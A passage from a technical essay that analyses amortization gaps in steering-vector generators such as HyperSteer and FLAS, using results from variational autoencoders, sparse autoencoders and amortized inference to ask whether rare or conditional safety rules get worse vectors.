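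Their theory of smoothing assumes that the encoder has unlimited capacity and trains with this noise, and that the permitted form can match every posterior. The encoder's best output for an image is then a weighted average of the correct parameters for all the training images, with more weight on those that resemble it. For example, suppose the correct value of a parameter is 4 for one training image and 0 for two similar ones. If the first image has weight 1 and the other two have weight 0.5 each, the encoder outputs 4 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2 for the first image.

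A rare training image can therefore still get about the right output if it is unlike every other image, because nearly all the weight then falls on the image itself. The output is more likely to be poor when the rare image closely resembles common ones that need a different output. An image missing from training gets a blend of the outputs that suit its nearest neighbours.

### When the network lacks information

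Even a perfect encoder can't use information missing from its input. In *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) studied networks that process sequential data, such as a drone's position over time. To save computation, designers often let the network use only past observations, although the true posterior also depends on future ones. Bayer and colleagues call the resulting loss the conditioning gap.

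Let C be the information the network receives and C′ the information it lacks. All cases with the same C must share a single q. The best shared q is

q(z) ∝ exp(average over C′ of log p(z | C, C′))

This can be a bad compromise because the formula averages logarithms, so a code that is nearly impossible in even one case gets a very low average, however plausible it is in the others. Suppose the true posterior is equally likely to be a normal distribution centred at −3 or one centred at 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives a single normal distribution centred at 0, where the density of each true posterior is about 1% of its maximum, although a reasonable summary would have two peaks. A larger network or a more flexible form doesn't help, since the formula already describes the best q that the cases can share.

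The size of the loss depends on how much the missing information matters. In one experiment, a model learned MNIST digits row by row. The top rows of a 3, 8, 9 and 0 can look alike, so the later rows are very informative. Giving the inference network the whole image raised the ELBO from −98.99 to −88.45. In another experiment, on traffic speeds near Seattle, full information raised the test score only from −2.97 to −2.78. Letting the network see the first seven measurements when it estimated the starting state worked just as well, at −2.75.

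A network can also receive all the information and then discard some of it. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that infer a whole function from n observed points. When the encoder averaged the points' features, the amortization gap shrank roughly as n^(−0.81), or about 43% with each doubling of n. When it also averaged products of features, which preserved information about how they vary together, the gap shrank as n^(−1.75), or 70% with each doubling. An encoder for steering instructions could similarly lose a condition or an exception, and later layers could not recover it.

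### A provable gap in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's encoder estimates the strength of every feature in an activation in a single pass. The non-amortized alternative is sparse coding, which solves a separate optimization problem for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual kind of encoder can't always match sparse coding.

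Suppose a model has N possible features, at most K of them active at once, and stores them in activations with M dimensions, where M is less than N. Optimization can recover the active features exactly, apart from their signs, if M is large enough compared with K log(N/K) and the features are not too similar in direction. The usual encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. Such an encoder provably gets some combinations of features wrong if K is at least 2.

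The proof is easiest to follow with three features stored in two dimensions. In the first step, each feature is active alone. Before the encoder sets negative values to zero, its output for the active feature must be correct, and its outputs for the other two must be zero or negative.

When features 1 and 2 are active together, each output is the sum of the outputs for each feature alone, because matrix multiplication is linear. Feature 1's output must still be correct, so feature 2 must add exactly zero to it. The same argument works for every pair, so each feature affects only its own output, and the three features produce outputs in three independent directions. But the encoder computes its outputs by multiplying a two-dimensional activation by a matrix, which can produce at most two independent directions.

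Training can't remove this gap, because it comes from the encoder's design. The theorem shows only that the encoder must fail on some combinations, though, and those need not be rare. O'Neill and colleagues point out that an encoder of this kind could still succeed on most inputs, and that the argument doesn't apply to networks with more layers. Steering generators have more layers, so the theorem doesn't show that they must have a gap.

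O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on artificial data, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered feature strengths, averaged over features, so a perfect score is 1. When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the usual kind, which has no hidden layer. When the features' directions were known but their strengths were not, optimizing the strengths separately for each input did best. It also did best when the methods had to learn both directions and strengths, scoring more than 10% above the rest. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the advantage of encoders with a hidden layer was slightly larger.

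On activations from GPT-2 Small, however, the separately optimized method had a higher reconstruction error (0.070) than the usual encoder (0.061) or the one with a hidden layer (0.055). O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they had not optimized this method for experiments of that size. The method also learned its own features and used fewer of them at a time, so its error isn't directly comparable with the encoders' errors. The amortization gap can't be negative if the reference is the best solution of the same form, so a result like this suggests that the reference was poor.

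*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by keeping the features fixed and changing only the inference method. It compares an encoder with matching pursuit, which selects features for each input and then solves for their best strengths. In one configuration, the two methods' selections overlapped by about 82%. Recalculating the strengths reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024 but took 2.6 times as much computation. The comparison distinguishes an encoder's errors in choosing features from its errors in setting their strengths.

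### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

The gaps measured in variational autoencoders are averages over images, so they don't show whether the gap is wider for rare images. For example, an amortization gap of 50 nats on 1% of MNIST images would account for only 0.5 nats of the 1.34-nat average.

O'Neill and colleagues came closer to testing rarity in an appendix, where they repeated their experiments with feature weights that followed a Zipf distribution. Each feature's weight was inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth feature had a tenth of the weight of the first. Low-weight features were active less often and more weakly. When encoders trained on the true strengths, the best scores rose from 0.6 with equally common features to about 0.8. When the methods had to learn both directions and strengths, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Sparse coding was still the best method in that setting,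 but by a smaller margin.

None of these scores is broken down by how common the feature was. If 12 common features scored 0.95 and 4 rare ones scored 0.35, the average would still be 0.8. We also can't infer the effect of rarity from sparse coding's smaller advantage, because that method had to learn the rare features' directions too and may have done so badly. Even separate scores would not isolate the effect of rarity, because the rare features were also weaker.

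There is better evidence about combinations that never appear in training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which an extra layer of 256 units made a sparse autoencoder's encoder almost perfect on familiar data. When tested on a combination of features missing from the training data, the encoder got every point wrong, assigning each one to features that had occurred together in training. In related tests, methods that optimize each input separately became nearly perfect once the activations had enough dimensions, while sparse autoencoders levelled off well below that. An encoder can therefore have almost no gap on familiar inputs but a large one on a new combination of familiar parts, and many unusual safety rules are such combinations.

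Statisticians have found similar problems with networks that perform Bayesian inference in one pass. These networks usually train on simulated data. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) points out that even a correct simulator can leave parts of the possible data uncovered, because it produces only a finite number of examples. Rare cases are the most likely to be missing. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for such networks, contrasts them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples separately for each dataset. If the sampler converges, it gives the correct posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. On data unlike its training data, a network may give an answer that isn't the posterior of any coherent model. According to *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified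 Simulators* (2026), the answers are often overconfident or misleading.

*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) compares a network's error with a standard sampler's on problems outside the network's training range. On problems with more data points than any in training, the network's error was 0.027, about eleven times the sampler's 0.0025. The network took 0.02 seconds and the sampler took 95. On problems with more dimensions, the network's error was 0.031 and the sampler's was 0.012. This test alone doesn't show whether the gap is wider than on problems within the training range.

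Reweighting the network's samples by their probability under the true model cut the error to 0.0013 on the problems with more data points, but only to 0.024 on those with more dimensions. Rohleff and Schropp (2026) use similar reweighting in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* to prove that a variational autoencoder's model parameters converge to a stationary point of the true likelihood, however poorly the encoder trains. Such corrections require a way to calculate each sample's true probability.

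Separate optimization does better than generation on only some kinds of unfamiliar input. *Model of Models* (2026) tests a network that generates a small specialist model for each new task, much as a steering generator produces vectors. The tasks were to fit sine waves. The paper compares this network with MAML, which starts from a shared set of weights and adjusts them to each task by gradient descent. When the test waves were taller than those in training, the generated models still worked well and MAML became unstable. When the waves had new frequencies, both methods failed, but MAML's errors were about half as large as the generated models'. Changing the frequency alters the pattern, rather than just rescaling it as a change in height does. The generator gave no sign that it had failed on the new frequencies, which the paper calls "confident wrongness".

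Disagreement among networks trained for the same job is one possible warning sign of amortization error. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) shows that the networks' average amortization error equals the error of their averaged prediction plus a term for their disagreement. Only the disagreement term can be estimated without knowing the correct answer. Suppose one network gives the true outcome a probability of 20% and another gives it 80%. Their average loss is 0.92 nats, and averaging the predictions to 50% reduces it to 0.69. If both networks give it 20%, the loss is 1.61 nats, but their disagreement is zero.

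## What the gap, rarity and systematic failure mean for steering

A steering generator could do badly on an unusual safety rule without having an amortization gap. The rule may be hard to enforce with any vector, or its test prompts may be harder than those for other rules. Telling these explanations apart requires defining the gap for a single instruction.

### The gap for one instruction

Let g(s) be the vector that the generator produces for instruction s, and let L(s, v) be the average loss on new base prompts when vector v steers the model. The amortization gap for s is

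gap(s) = L(s, g(s)) − min over v of L(s, v)

The minimum is the lowest loss that any single vector can reach. Finding it involves choosing the vector's length, which sets the steering strength, as well as its direction. The definition follows Cremer and colleagues' definition for variational autoencoders, with a steering vector in place of q. Like the version in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, it applies to one case at a time, so it can be used to compare common and rare instructions.

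L can be any measure where lower is better, such as HyperSteer's training loss or the share of answers that break a rule. For steering scores, where higher is better, the gap is the best vector's score minus the generated vector's score.

The approximation gap is the difference between the best single vector and the best possible change to the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a likely sign of this gap. The paper compares the activation difference for each pair of training examples with the steering vector computed from all the pairs. Steering works better when these differences point in similar directions. When they don't, a constant vector does not steer the behaviour reliably, and a better generator of constant vectors would probably not help. But the average difference may not be the best vector, so another single vector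 might still work.

The minimum must also cover the same kind of intervention the generator produces. In one of the MNIST models that Cremer and colleagues trained, the shared encoder output a flexible distribution and reached an ELBO of −91.79, while optimizing the simple form separately for each image reached only −113.54. With the simple form as the reference, the encoder would seem to have a gap of about −22 nats.

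The changes that FLAS and HyperSteer's cross-attention variant make depend on the base prompt, so a fixed vector is also the wrong reference for them. The HyperSteer variant should be compared with the best vector for each base prompt.

### True and measured gaps

If the generator outputs a single vector, the true gap can't be negative, because g(s) is one of the vectors the minimum covers. But nobody knows the best vector, so researchers have to compare g(s) with a reference fit, v̂:

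measured gap = L(s, g(s)) − L(s, v̂) = true gap − reference error

The reference error is L(s, v̂) minus the minimum loss. When it exceeds the true gap, the measured gap is negative. In this invented example, the losses are for one instruction:

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best change of any form | 1.5 |
| Best single vector | 1.9 |
| Vector fitted to 144 examples | 2.0 |
| Generated vector | 2.2 |
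| Vector fitted to 6 examples | 2.4 |

The approximation gap is 0.4 and the true amortization gap is 0.3. The measured gap is 0.2 with the 144-example reference and −0.2 with the 6-example reference. An experimenter would see only the last three rows.

The measured gap can be negative. On held-in instructions, Sun and colleagues report steering scores of 0.512 and 0.751 for HyperSteer's instruction-only variant on the two Gemma models. ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 and 0.630, so the gaps are −0.003 and −0.121, possibly because ReFT-r1 also trains its vector to detect the concept, which may make it worse at steering.

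Wu and colleagues' supervised steering vector is closer to the minimum in the formula. It is a vector w, added at every token and trained only to make the example responses more probable. Even so, it can be a poor reference. When Yang and colleagues tested English text instructions on the larger Gemma, the vector raised the steering score by only 0.06 over no steering, while ReFT-r1 raised it by 0.58.

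#### What a generator gains from other instructions

A generator can also beat its references because it learns from many instructions at once. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) explains that when a network trains on noisy answers that are correct on average, the predictions that minimize the expected squared error are the exact answers. Suppose four similar instructions all need a value of 2 in some dimension, and fits from a few examples give 0, 1, 3 and 4. A network that predicts their average gets 2, which is closer than any of the fits. Averaging can't remove an error that all the fits share, though, and it helps only if the instructions need similar vectors.

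The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) suggests that a network trained directly on the objective can have a similar advantage. The network may do well where gradient descent on a single problem does badly, because it can use information from other problems.

The benefit varies between generators. Yang and colleagues trained methods on 24 examples per instruction and measured the improvement in steering score on the larger Gemma. HyperSteer gained 0.714, ReFT-r1 0.233, DiffMean 0.209 and FLAS 0.171. The measured gap, ReFT-r1's gain minus the generator's, is −0.481 for HyperSteer and 0.062 for FLAS. Each method kept the steering strength that had worked best with the full data, which may have disadvantaged some of them.

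References fitted to so few examples are also unstable. On the smaller Gemma, ReFT-r1 gained 0.103 on average, but its gain on a given instruction had a standard deviation of 0.063 across the different sets of 24 examples that Yang and colleagues drew. Some of that is ordinary variation between answers, since a control with randomly grouped examples varied by 0.034.

The sign of the measured gap can depend on the reference method. Maiorca and colleagues gave several methods a single sentence describing each concept and scored how well the resulting images matched it. HyperTransport scored 0.251, *LinEAS* 0.307, and contrastive activation addition 0.215, barely above the 0.205 for no steering. HyperTransport's gap is therefore 0.056 against *LinEAS* and −0.036 against contrastive activation addition. But *LinEAS* had overfitted, and its images matched the original prompt much less well than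 HyperTransport's did (0.328 against 0.441), so its higher concept score doesn't make it the better fit overall.

### The drop on held-out instructions

A generator's score usually drops between held-in and held-out instructions, but the drop is not the amortization gap. It compares different instructions, and one set may be harder than the other. To measure a change in the gap, the experimenter also needs individual fits for both sets. Maiorca and colleagues provide these for one of their image generators:

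| | Concept score, training concepts | Concept score, unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| HyperTransport | 0.295 | 0.280 |
| *LinEAS*, fitted to each concept | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Measured gap | −0.015 | −0.002 |

HyperTransport's score dropped by 0.015. *LinEAS* dropped by 0.002 even though it was fitted to every concept, so the unseen concepts may have been slightly harder. The measured gap therefore rose by 0.013.

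The gap in the score for matching the original prompt shrank instead, from 0.028 to 0.015. HyperTransport seems to have steered more weakly on unseen concepts, adding less of the concept and preserving more of the original image. A higher steering strength might recover some of the lost concept score.

### Why distance between vectors is a poor measure

It would be cheaper to compare the generated vector with the fitted one directly, without producing and judging any text. But different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with the Jacobian J, a matrix that approximates how a small change in the activations affects the model's scores for possible next tokens:

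change in scores ≈ αJv

If Ju = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then v and v + u have the same effect under this approximation, as does v + cu for any number c. The steering vector is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that we can't tell from the behaviour which of these infinitely many vectors was used.

For example, suppose the activations have two dimensions and only the first affects the output. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) have the same effect, although the distance between them is 5. The vector (−2, 0) is closer to (2, 0), at a distance of 4, but has the opposite effect.

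Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits on two language models. For each trait, they made one vector from the average difference between contrasting prompts and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions. Yet the sentiment of the steered answers differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This suggests that very different vectors may steer a model similarly, but the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

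Outputs can also differ even when their trait scores are similar. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, the formality vector moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. A classifier that rates only formality could miss a change that matters for safety.

Even if no two vectors are exactly equivalent, distance from the reference is still a poor measure of how well a generated vector works. The output is more sensitive to some directions than others, so a vector far from the reference can work well when a closer one works badly. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* warns that training a network to copy known solutions can fail when a problem has many of them. The same caution applies to evaluating a generated vector by comparing it with a single reference.

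### Four senses of "rare"

An instruction may be rare because it has few training examples, is unlike every training instruction, is poorly represented in the steered model, or is seldom used. It can be rare in one of these senses and common in the others.

Suppose the instruction "Answer in the style of a shipping forecast" has only five training examples, but the training data include many weather reports and radio announcements. If the steered model knows the style well and a sailing app uses the instruction every day, the instruction is rare only in its number of training examples. A generator might handle it well by learning from similar instructions. Sun and colleagues' data can't test this because every training instruction has the same number of base prompts.

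An instruction can also be missing from training while similar instructions are present. Maiorca and colleagues found that the average distance, in CLIP's representation, from each unseen concept to the training concepts ranged from about 0.27 to 0.70. They take this as evidence of genuine generalization, but they report scores only as averages over all the unseen concepts, so we can't tell whether quality falls with distance. Their full list includes neon alley, neon cityscape, neon metropolis and neon Tokyo, so a random split will often leave an unseen concept with similar ones in training.

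Distance also depends on the encoder. When Maiorca and colleagues used a large CLIP encoder, the concept score was 0.018 lower on unseen concepts than on training concepts. With MiniLM, which encodes only text, it was 0.031 lower on the same concepts. An encoder might put the safety rule "Discuss doses only with clinicians" very close to "Discuss doses with everyone except clinicians", although the two require opposite behaviour.

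An instruction to use a language that the steered model barely learned is an example of poor representation. Even with thousands of training examples, a steering vector can't supply vocabulary the frozen model lacks. The best possible vector would fail too, so most of the loss would be an approximation gap. AxBench probably has few such instructions, because its labels describe features found in Gemma's own activations.

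How often people use an instruction after training doesn't affect the generator's weights, so infrequent use can't widen the amortization gap by itself. If the gap does depend on rarity, it most likely involves instructions that had few examples or few similar instructions in the training data. Infrequent use does give people fewer chances to notice a faulty vector.

#### Rare base prompts

A common instruction can apply only to rare base prompts. An operator might include the rule "If the user reports a smell of gas, tell them to leave the building" in every conversation, although only one user in 100,000 reports one. If the vector failed on every such report, the failure rate over all conversations would be only 0.001%. For such a rule, L has to come mainly from base prompts that trigger it, with some near misses to catch false alarms.

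Yang and colleagues tested familiar instructions on unfamiliar base prompts by switching the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the larger Gemma, HyperSteer's gain in steering score fell from 0.91 to 0.70 and ReFT-r1's fell from 0.58 to 0.35, so the measured gap between them hardly changed. On the smaller model, HyperSteer lost 0.25 and ReFT-r1 lost 0.15, so HyperSteer's advantage shrank. A generator's failure on unusual base prompts counts towards the amortization gap only if a fitted vector would have done better on the same prompts.

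### Safety-critical and systematic

An instruction is safety-critical if failing to follow it could cause serious harm, whatever its topic. "Mention medicines" is a medical instruction, but ignoring it is usually harmless. "Use metric units" could be safety-critical in a tool that calculates doses, even though it sounds like a matter of style. Failure can also mean applying an instruction too widely, for example by refusing to give a clinician dosage information in an emergency.

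The gap is systematic if it tends to rise with rarity among instructions on which individual fitting does equally well. One bad vector for one rare rule isn't enough to show this. Fitting must do equally well on the instructions being compared because rare instructions may be harder for every method, and because a low fitted score limits how large the gap can be. If a fitted vector has a steering score of only 0.2, the gap can't exceed 0.2, however bad the generator is.

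The examples below apply the definitions to three kinds of instruction: a rare but easy style, a common but hard refusal rule, and a rare conditional prohibition. They also include a common style for comparison. The failure rates are invented.

| Instruction | Best vector fails | Generated vector fails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common style: write like a news report | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Rare style: write like an auction catalogue | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
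| Common refusal rule: do not help with crimes | 35% | 37% | 2 points |
| Rare conditional prohibition: do not give dosage advice for children unless the user is a clinician | 35% | 60% | 25 points |

The auction-catalogue style has a large amortization gap, but its failures are merely annoying. The refusal rule is safety-critical and fails often, but nearly all of its failures would remain even with the best vector, so improving the generator would prevent at most 2 failures in every 100 cases.

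The dosage rule is safety-critical and has a large gap. Its best vector fails as often as the refusal rule's best vector, so how well fitting works can't explain the difference between the two rules' gaps. The two styles show the same pattern. If this pattern held across many such pairs, the gap would be systematic.

A large amortization gap doesn't necessarily mean more total harm. If base prompts trigger the refusal rule 10,000 times a year and the dosage rule 50 times, the generated vectors would fail 3,700 times on the first and 30 times on the second. If the best vector for the dosage rule failed 58% of the time instead of 35%, the gap would be only 2 points, but the generated vector would still fail 60% of the time. The operator would then need a different form of intervention, because a better generator of the same kind of vector could hardly help.

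## Why rarity might widen the gap, and why it might not

A simple argument suggests that steering generators should have larger amortization gaps on rare instructions:

1. Training minimizes the average loss over all the training examples.
2. A generator has limited capacity and limited data, so it can't produce the best vector for every instruction.
3. Rare instructions make up little of the average, so errors on them cost little.
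4. Training will therefore leave larger errors in their vectors.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also depends on how much a rare instruction has in common with other instructions.

### How averaging can sacrifice a minority

HyperSteer and FLAS are both trained to minimize average loss. Jin and colleagues also keep the version of FLAS with the lowest average loss on validation examples, so training may end while results on rare instructions are still improving.

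Minimizing an average doesn't by itself sacrifice rare instructions, though. If a generator could output any vector for any instruction, it would reach the lowest average by giving every instruction its own best vector, even an instruction that made up a millionth of the data. An instruction's share of the data matters only when fitting that instruction conflicts with something else, such as fitting other instructions.

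Every instruction in HyperSteer's training data has the same number of base prompts, but a kind of instruction can still be rare. Suppose 16 of the 16,000 instructions were conditional prohibitions, and a change to the weights would lower the loss on each of them by 0.5. Those 16 improvements would lower the average loss by only 0.0005. If the same change raised the loss on every other instruction by 0.001, the average would rise overall, so training would tend not to make the change.

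Language models can neglect a minority of their data in this way. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. Even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, its accuracy at a 20% share was still near zero. Larger models could learn from a smaller share.

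Gu and colleagues compare a model with someone packing a knapsack, who chooses the items worth the most for the space they take. Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 0.1 or the loss on web text by 0.02. If biographies are 10% of the data, using the unit for them lowers the average loss by 0.01, while using it for web text lowers the average loss by 0.018, so the unit goes to web text. If biographies are 30% of the data, the figures are 0.03 and 0.014, so the unit goes to biographies. This explains why a small increase in the biographies' share can take the model from learning almost nothing about them to learning a lot. A similar threshold appeared when the rare data taught a skill, calculating the slope between two points.

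But biographies are an extreme case, because knowing one person's birth date doesn't help predict another's. Steering instructions overlap much more. A share of 20% is also far from rare, so the thresholds themselves don't apply to steering.

Steering generators may also have more capacity than they need. FLAS scored 1.015 on held-out instructions with one FlowBlock, 1.009 with two and 0.996 with three, and the differences were not statistically significant. HyperSteer did benefit from extra layers, mostly on held-out instructions. But all of these scores are averages over ordinary AxBench instructions, so extra capacity could help a few unusual instructions a great deal without changing the average much.

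There is better evidence that limited training data is a problem. When Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on 1,862 instructions, the standard deviation of average scores across held-out instructions was 0.389. With the full collection of about 16,000, it fell to 0.241 and the overall average rose. A generator trained on fewer instructions seems to work well on some unfamiliar instructions and badly on others. The extra instructions may have helped by providing closer matches for the ones that did badly, but the published figures don't show which instructions improved.

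### A generator that can be solved exactly

An invented example, which doesn't come from any of the papers, shows how the number of training examples could affect the gap. Suppose each instruction has a separate code, so the generator is just a table with one vector w per instruction. It learns nothing about one instruction from another. The best vector for an instruction is v\*, which has length one, and each of its n training examples adds a loss of ½‖w − v\*‖². Training also includes a ridge penalty, ½k‖w‖², which discourages long vectors. (FLAS's training uses weight decay, which has a similar effect on the network's weights.) The total for the instruction is

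½n‖w − v\*‖² + ½k‖w‖²

At the minimum, the derivative n(w − v\*) + kw is zero, so

w = n/(n + k) · v\*

The generated vector points in the right direction but is too short. Its loss exceeds the best vector's by ½(k/(n + k))², which is the amortization gap. The first three rows below use this formula with k = 8. In the last two rows, the rare instruction has the same code as a common one, so both get the same vector.

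| Training examples | w as a multiple of v\* | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2, plus 72 for an instruction with the same best vector | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 2, plus 72 for an instruction with the opposite best vector | −0.85 | 1.72 |

With separate codes, the gap is 64 times as large for an instruction with 2 examples as for one with 72. The other instructions have no effect on the rare one here, so it competes only with the penalty.

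This kind of error is easy to correct if someone notices it. Making the vector five times as strong would turn 0.20 into 1. FLAS behaves somewhat like this when training instructions are scarce. In versions trained on about 500 or 1,900 instructions, increasing the flow time T greatly raised the held-out concept score. But an operator with a new safety rule would not know how much to strengthen the vector, and the right amount would differ between rules.

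Real generators use text encoders rather than a separate code for each instruction. Maiorca and colleagues point out that a generator could in principle learn from separate codes but could not generalize to new concepts. Text encoders give similar codes to instructions with similar wording or meaning. If those instructions also need similar vectors, as in the fourth row, training on common instructions helps with rare ones. This may be why HyperSteer kept much of its effect when Yang and colleagues trained it on only a few examples per instruction, although FLAS needed more. Every instruction in that test had equally few examples, so it doesn't show what happens when rare instructions are trained alongside common ones.

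The last row has the largest gap in the table, more than three times the gap without steering. The common instruction has so many more examples that the rare one gets nearly the opposite of the vector it needs. The pair of rules about discussing doses "only with clinicians" and "with everyone except clinicians" could cause this if an encoder gave them almost the same code. Shu and colleagues' theory of smoothed encoders leads to the same conclusion. Having few examples is therefore a bigger problem when a common instruction with a similar code needs the opposite vector.

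### Rare combinations of familiar parts

A combination of instructions can be absent from the training data even if each of its parts appears there often. Suppose the best vectors for "answer in French" and "write formally" are (2, 0) and (0, 3). The encoder represents "answer formally in French" as the sum of the codes for the two parts, and the generator multiplies this sum by a matrix. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the output is the sum of the two vectors, (2, 3). If that is also the best vector for the combination, the amortization gap is zero, however rare the combination is.

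This is a counterexample to the claim that rarity must widen the gap, but only if the generator is linear in the parts and the best vectors add up in the same way.

Some steering systems do rely on addition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with a built-in vector for each of its concepts. To steer towards several concepts at once, the program adds their vectors and rescales the sum to length one, which weakens each vector's contribution. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length one are each scaled down to about 0.71 of their original length.

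Vision-language models provide some evidence that combinations of features have consistent vectors. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape. The aim was to make a model report, for example, a blue triangle in place of a red square without changing what it reported about a third object. Vectors computed from average activations succeeded 78.1% of the time on Qwen and 75.3% on Gemma, while vectors from an ordinary linear classifier succeeded at most 2% of the time on any of the three models tested. The paper suggests that the models combine colour and shape additively. But each vector came from examples of the whole combination, so the test doesn't show that adding separately fitted "blue" and "triangle" vectors would work.

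Colours and shapes are also easier to combine than many instructions are. Jin and colleagues leave steering towards several concepts at once for future work on FLAS.

#### Negation

Adding a vector for each part of an instruction stops working when one part changes what another part should do. Suppose the best vector for "mention music" is (1, 0) and the best vector for "mention sport" is (0, 1), and that prohibiting either topic requires the opposite vector. If the generator is linear in the parts, it adds the same vector for "do not" to every topic. But that vector would have to be (−2, 0) to turn (1, 0) into (−1, 0) and (0, −2) to turn (0, 1) into (0, −1), so no single vector works for both topics.

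A compromise is the midpoint, (−1, −1). With this vector, "do not mention music" produces (0, −1), which suppresses sport and has no effect on music. More training examples would not help, because the problem is the form of the generator.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the person steering the model chooses whether to steer towards a concept or away from it. A steering generator has to infer this from the instruction's wording, and "do not" has to reverse the vector for whatever follows it.

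#### Exceptions

An exception makes the correct change depend on the base prompt. Take the rule against dosage advice for children, with its exception for clinicians, and let r be the change that makes the model decline. The correct changes are:

| Base prompt | User is a clinician | User is not a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about a child's dose | 0 | r |
| Asks about anything else | 0 | 0 |

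A generator that adds one contribution for the question and another for the user can't produce this table. Changing the user from a clinician to someone else would change its output by the same amount in both rows, but the change should add r in the top row and nothing in the bottom row. The generator's output has to depend on the combination of question and user.

HyperSteer's cross-attention variant and FLAS both take the base prompt into account, and neither is linear, so they could in principle learn to handle negations and exceptions. But their training does little to teach this, because nearly all of AxBench's instructions name something to include. Sun and colleagues also left out AxBench's negative examples, which are responses without the concept, when training HyperSteer, and FLAS too trains only on positive examples. Both generators are therefore trained only on cases where the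 instruction should be carried out, whereas a rule with a narrow trigger should have no effect on most base prompts.

The size of the gap for a rare safety rule may therefore depend more on the rule's structure than on its topic. "Mention a helpline and use simple words" could be rare and still easy to generate a vector for. "Mention a helpline unless the user has asked you not to" uses equally familiar words but requires an interaction between them.

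### Collapse towards a shared direction

A generator can also fail by producing nearly the same change for every instruction. Jin and colleagues say that early in training, the language-modelling loss gives FLAS only a weak signal for distinguishing instructions, so its velocity field can collapse to a single direction. The training data may make this more likely. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses for all the instructions, so a change that makes the steered model write more like GPT-4o-mini should lower the loss on every example, while a change that adds legal terminology helps with only a few.

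FLAS's training includes a diversity penalty to prevent the collapse. For each training example in a batch, the program averages the last step's velocities over all tokens. It computes the cosine between these averages for every pair of examples with different instructions and adds a tenth of the mean cosine to the loss. Without the penalty, the smaller Gemma model's score on held-out instructions fell from 1.015 to 0.932.

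Increasing the strength did not make up for the difference. Without the penalty, the concept score levelled off at about 1.05 near T = 1.5, then declined. With the penalty, it kept rising and reached 1.33 at T = 4, where the fluency score was 0.85, compared with about 0.2 without the penalty. In the ridge example, by contrast, the vector was only too short. If part of the change is unrelated to the instruction, increasing the strength increases that part too.

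A shared direction would probably suit common instructions better than rare ones, because common instructions have more influence on it. The experiment doesn't test this. Jin and colleagues report the comparison only for held-out instructions, so it's unclear whether the damage was smaller for held-in instructions. The standard deviation of scores between instructions was 0.266 without the penalty and 0.241 with it, which gives little sign that a few instructions accounted for most of the damage.

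Not every shared component is harmful. Even with the penalty, FLAS first moves an activation in much the same direction for every instruction, then bends its path towards a region specific to the instruction. HyperSteer's cross-attention variant produced more similar vectors across instructions than its instruction-only variant did, yet scored much higher. Sun and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared wording in the prompts.

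The diversity penalty could harm some rare instructions. Two of the instructions in FLAS's case studies are "numbers and their related formatting in data representation" and "numerical references or identifiers". They probably need similar vectors, but when two such instructions appear in the same batch, the penalty pushes their vectors apart. A rare instruction that benefits from a similar common instruction's examples could lose some of that benefit. Pushing the vectors apart is useful, however, for two otherwise identical rules where one says "only" and the other says "except".

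### Encoders that represent an instruction poorly

Maiorca and colleagues trained HyperTransport with several encoders, keeping everything else the same, to see how much the encoder matters. The table gives the concept scores. The unsteered image generator scored 0.204, and the last column shows what share of the improvement over that score was lost on unseen concepts.

| Encoder | Training concepts | Unseen concepts | Improvement lost |
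|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-bigG | 0.288 | 0.270 | 21% |
| BGE Large | 0.283 | 0.258 | 32% |
| MiniLM | 0.282 | 0.251 | 40% |
| ModernBERT Large | 0.243 | 0.230 | 33% |

Maiorca and colleagues describe MiniLM's drop from 0.282 to 0.251 as an 11% reduction. That figure understates the drop, because an intervention with no effect would still score about 0.204.

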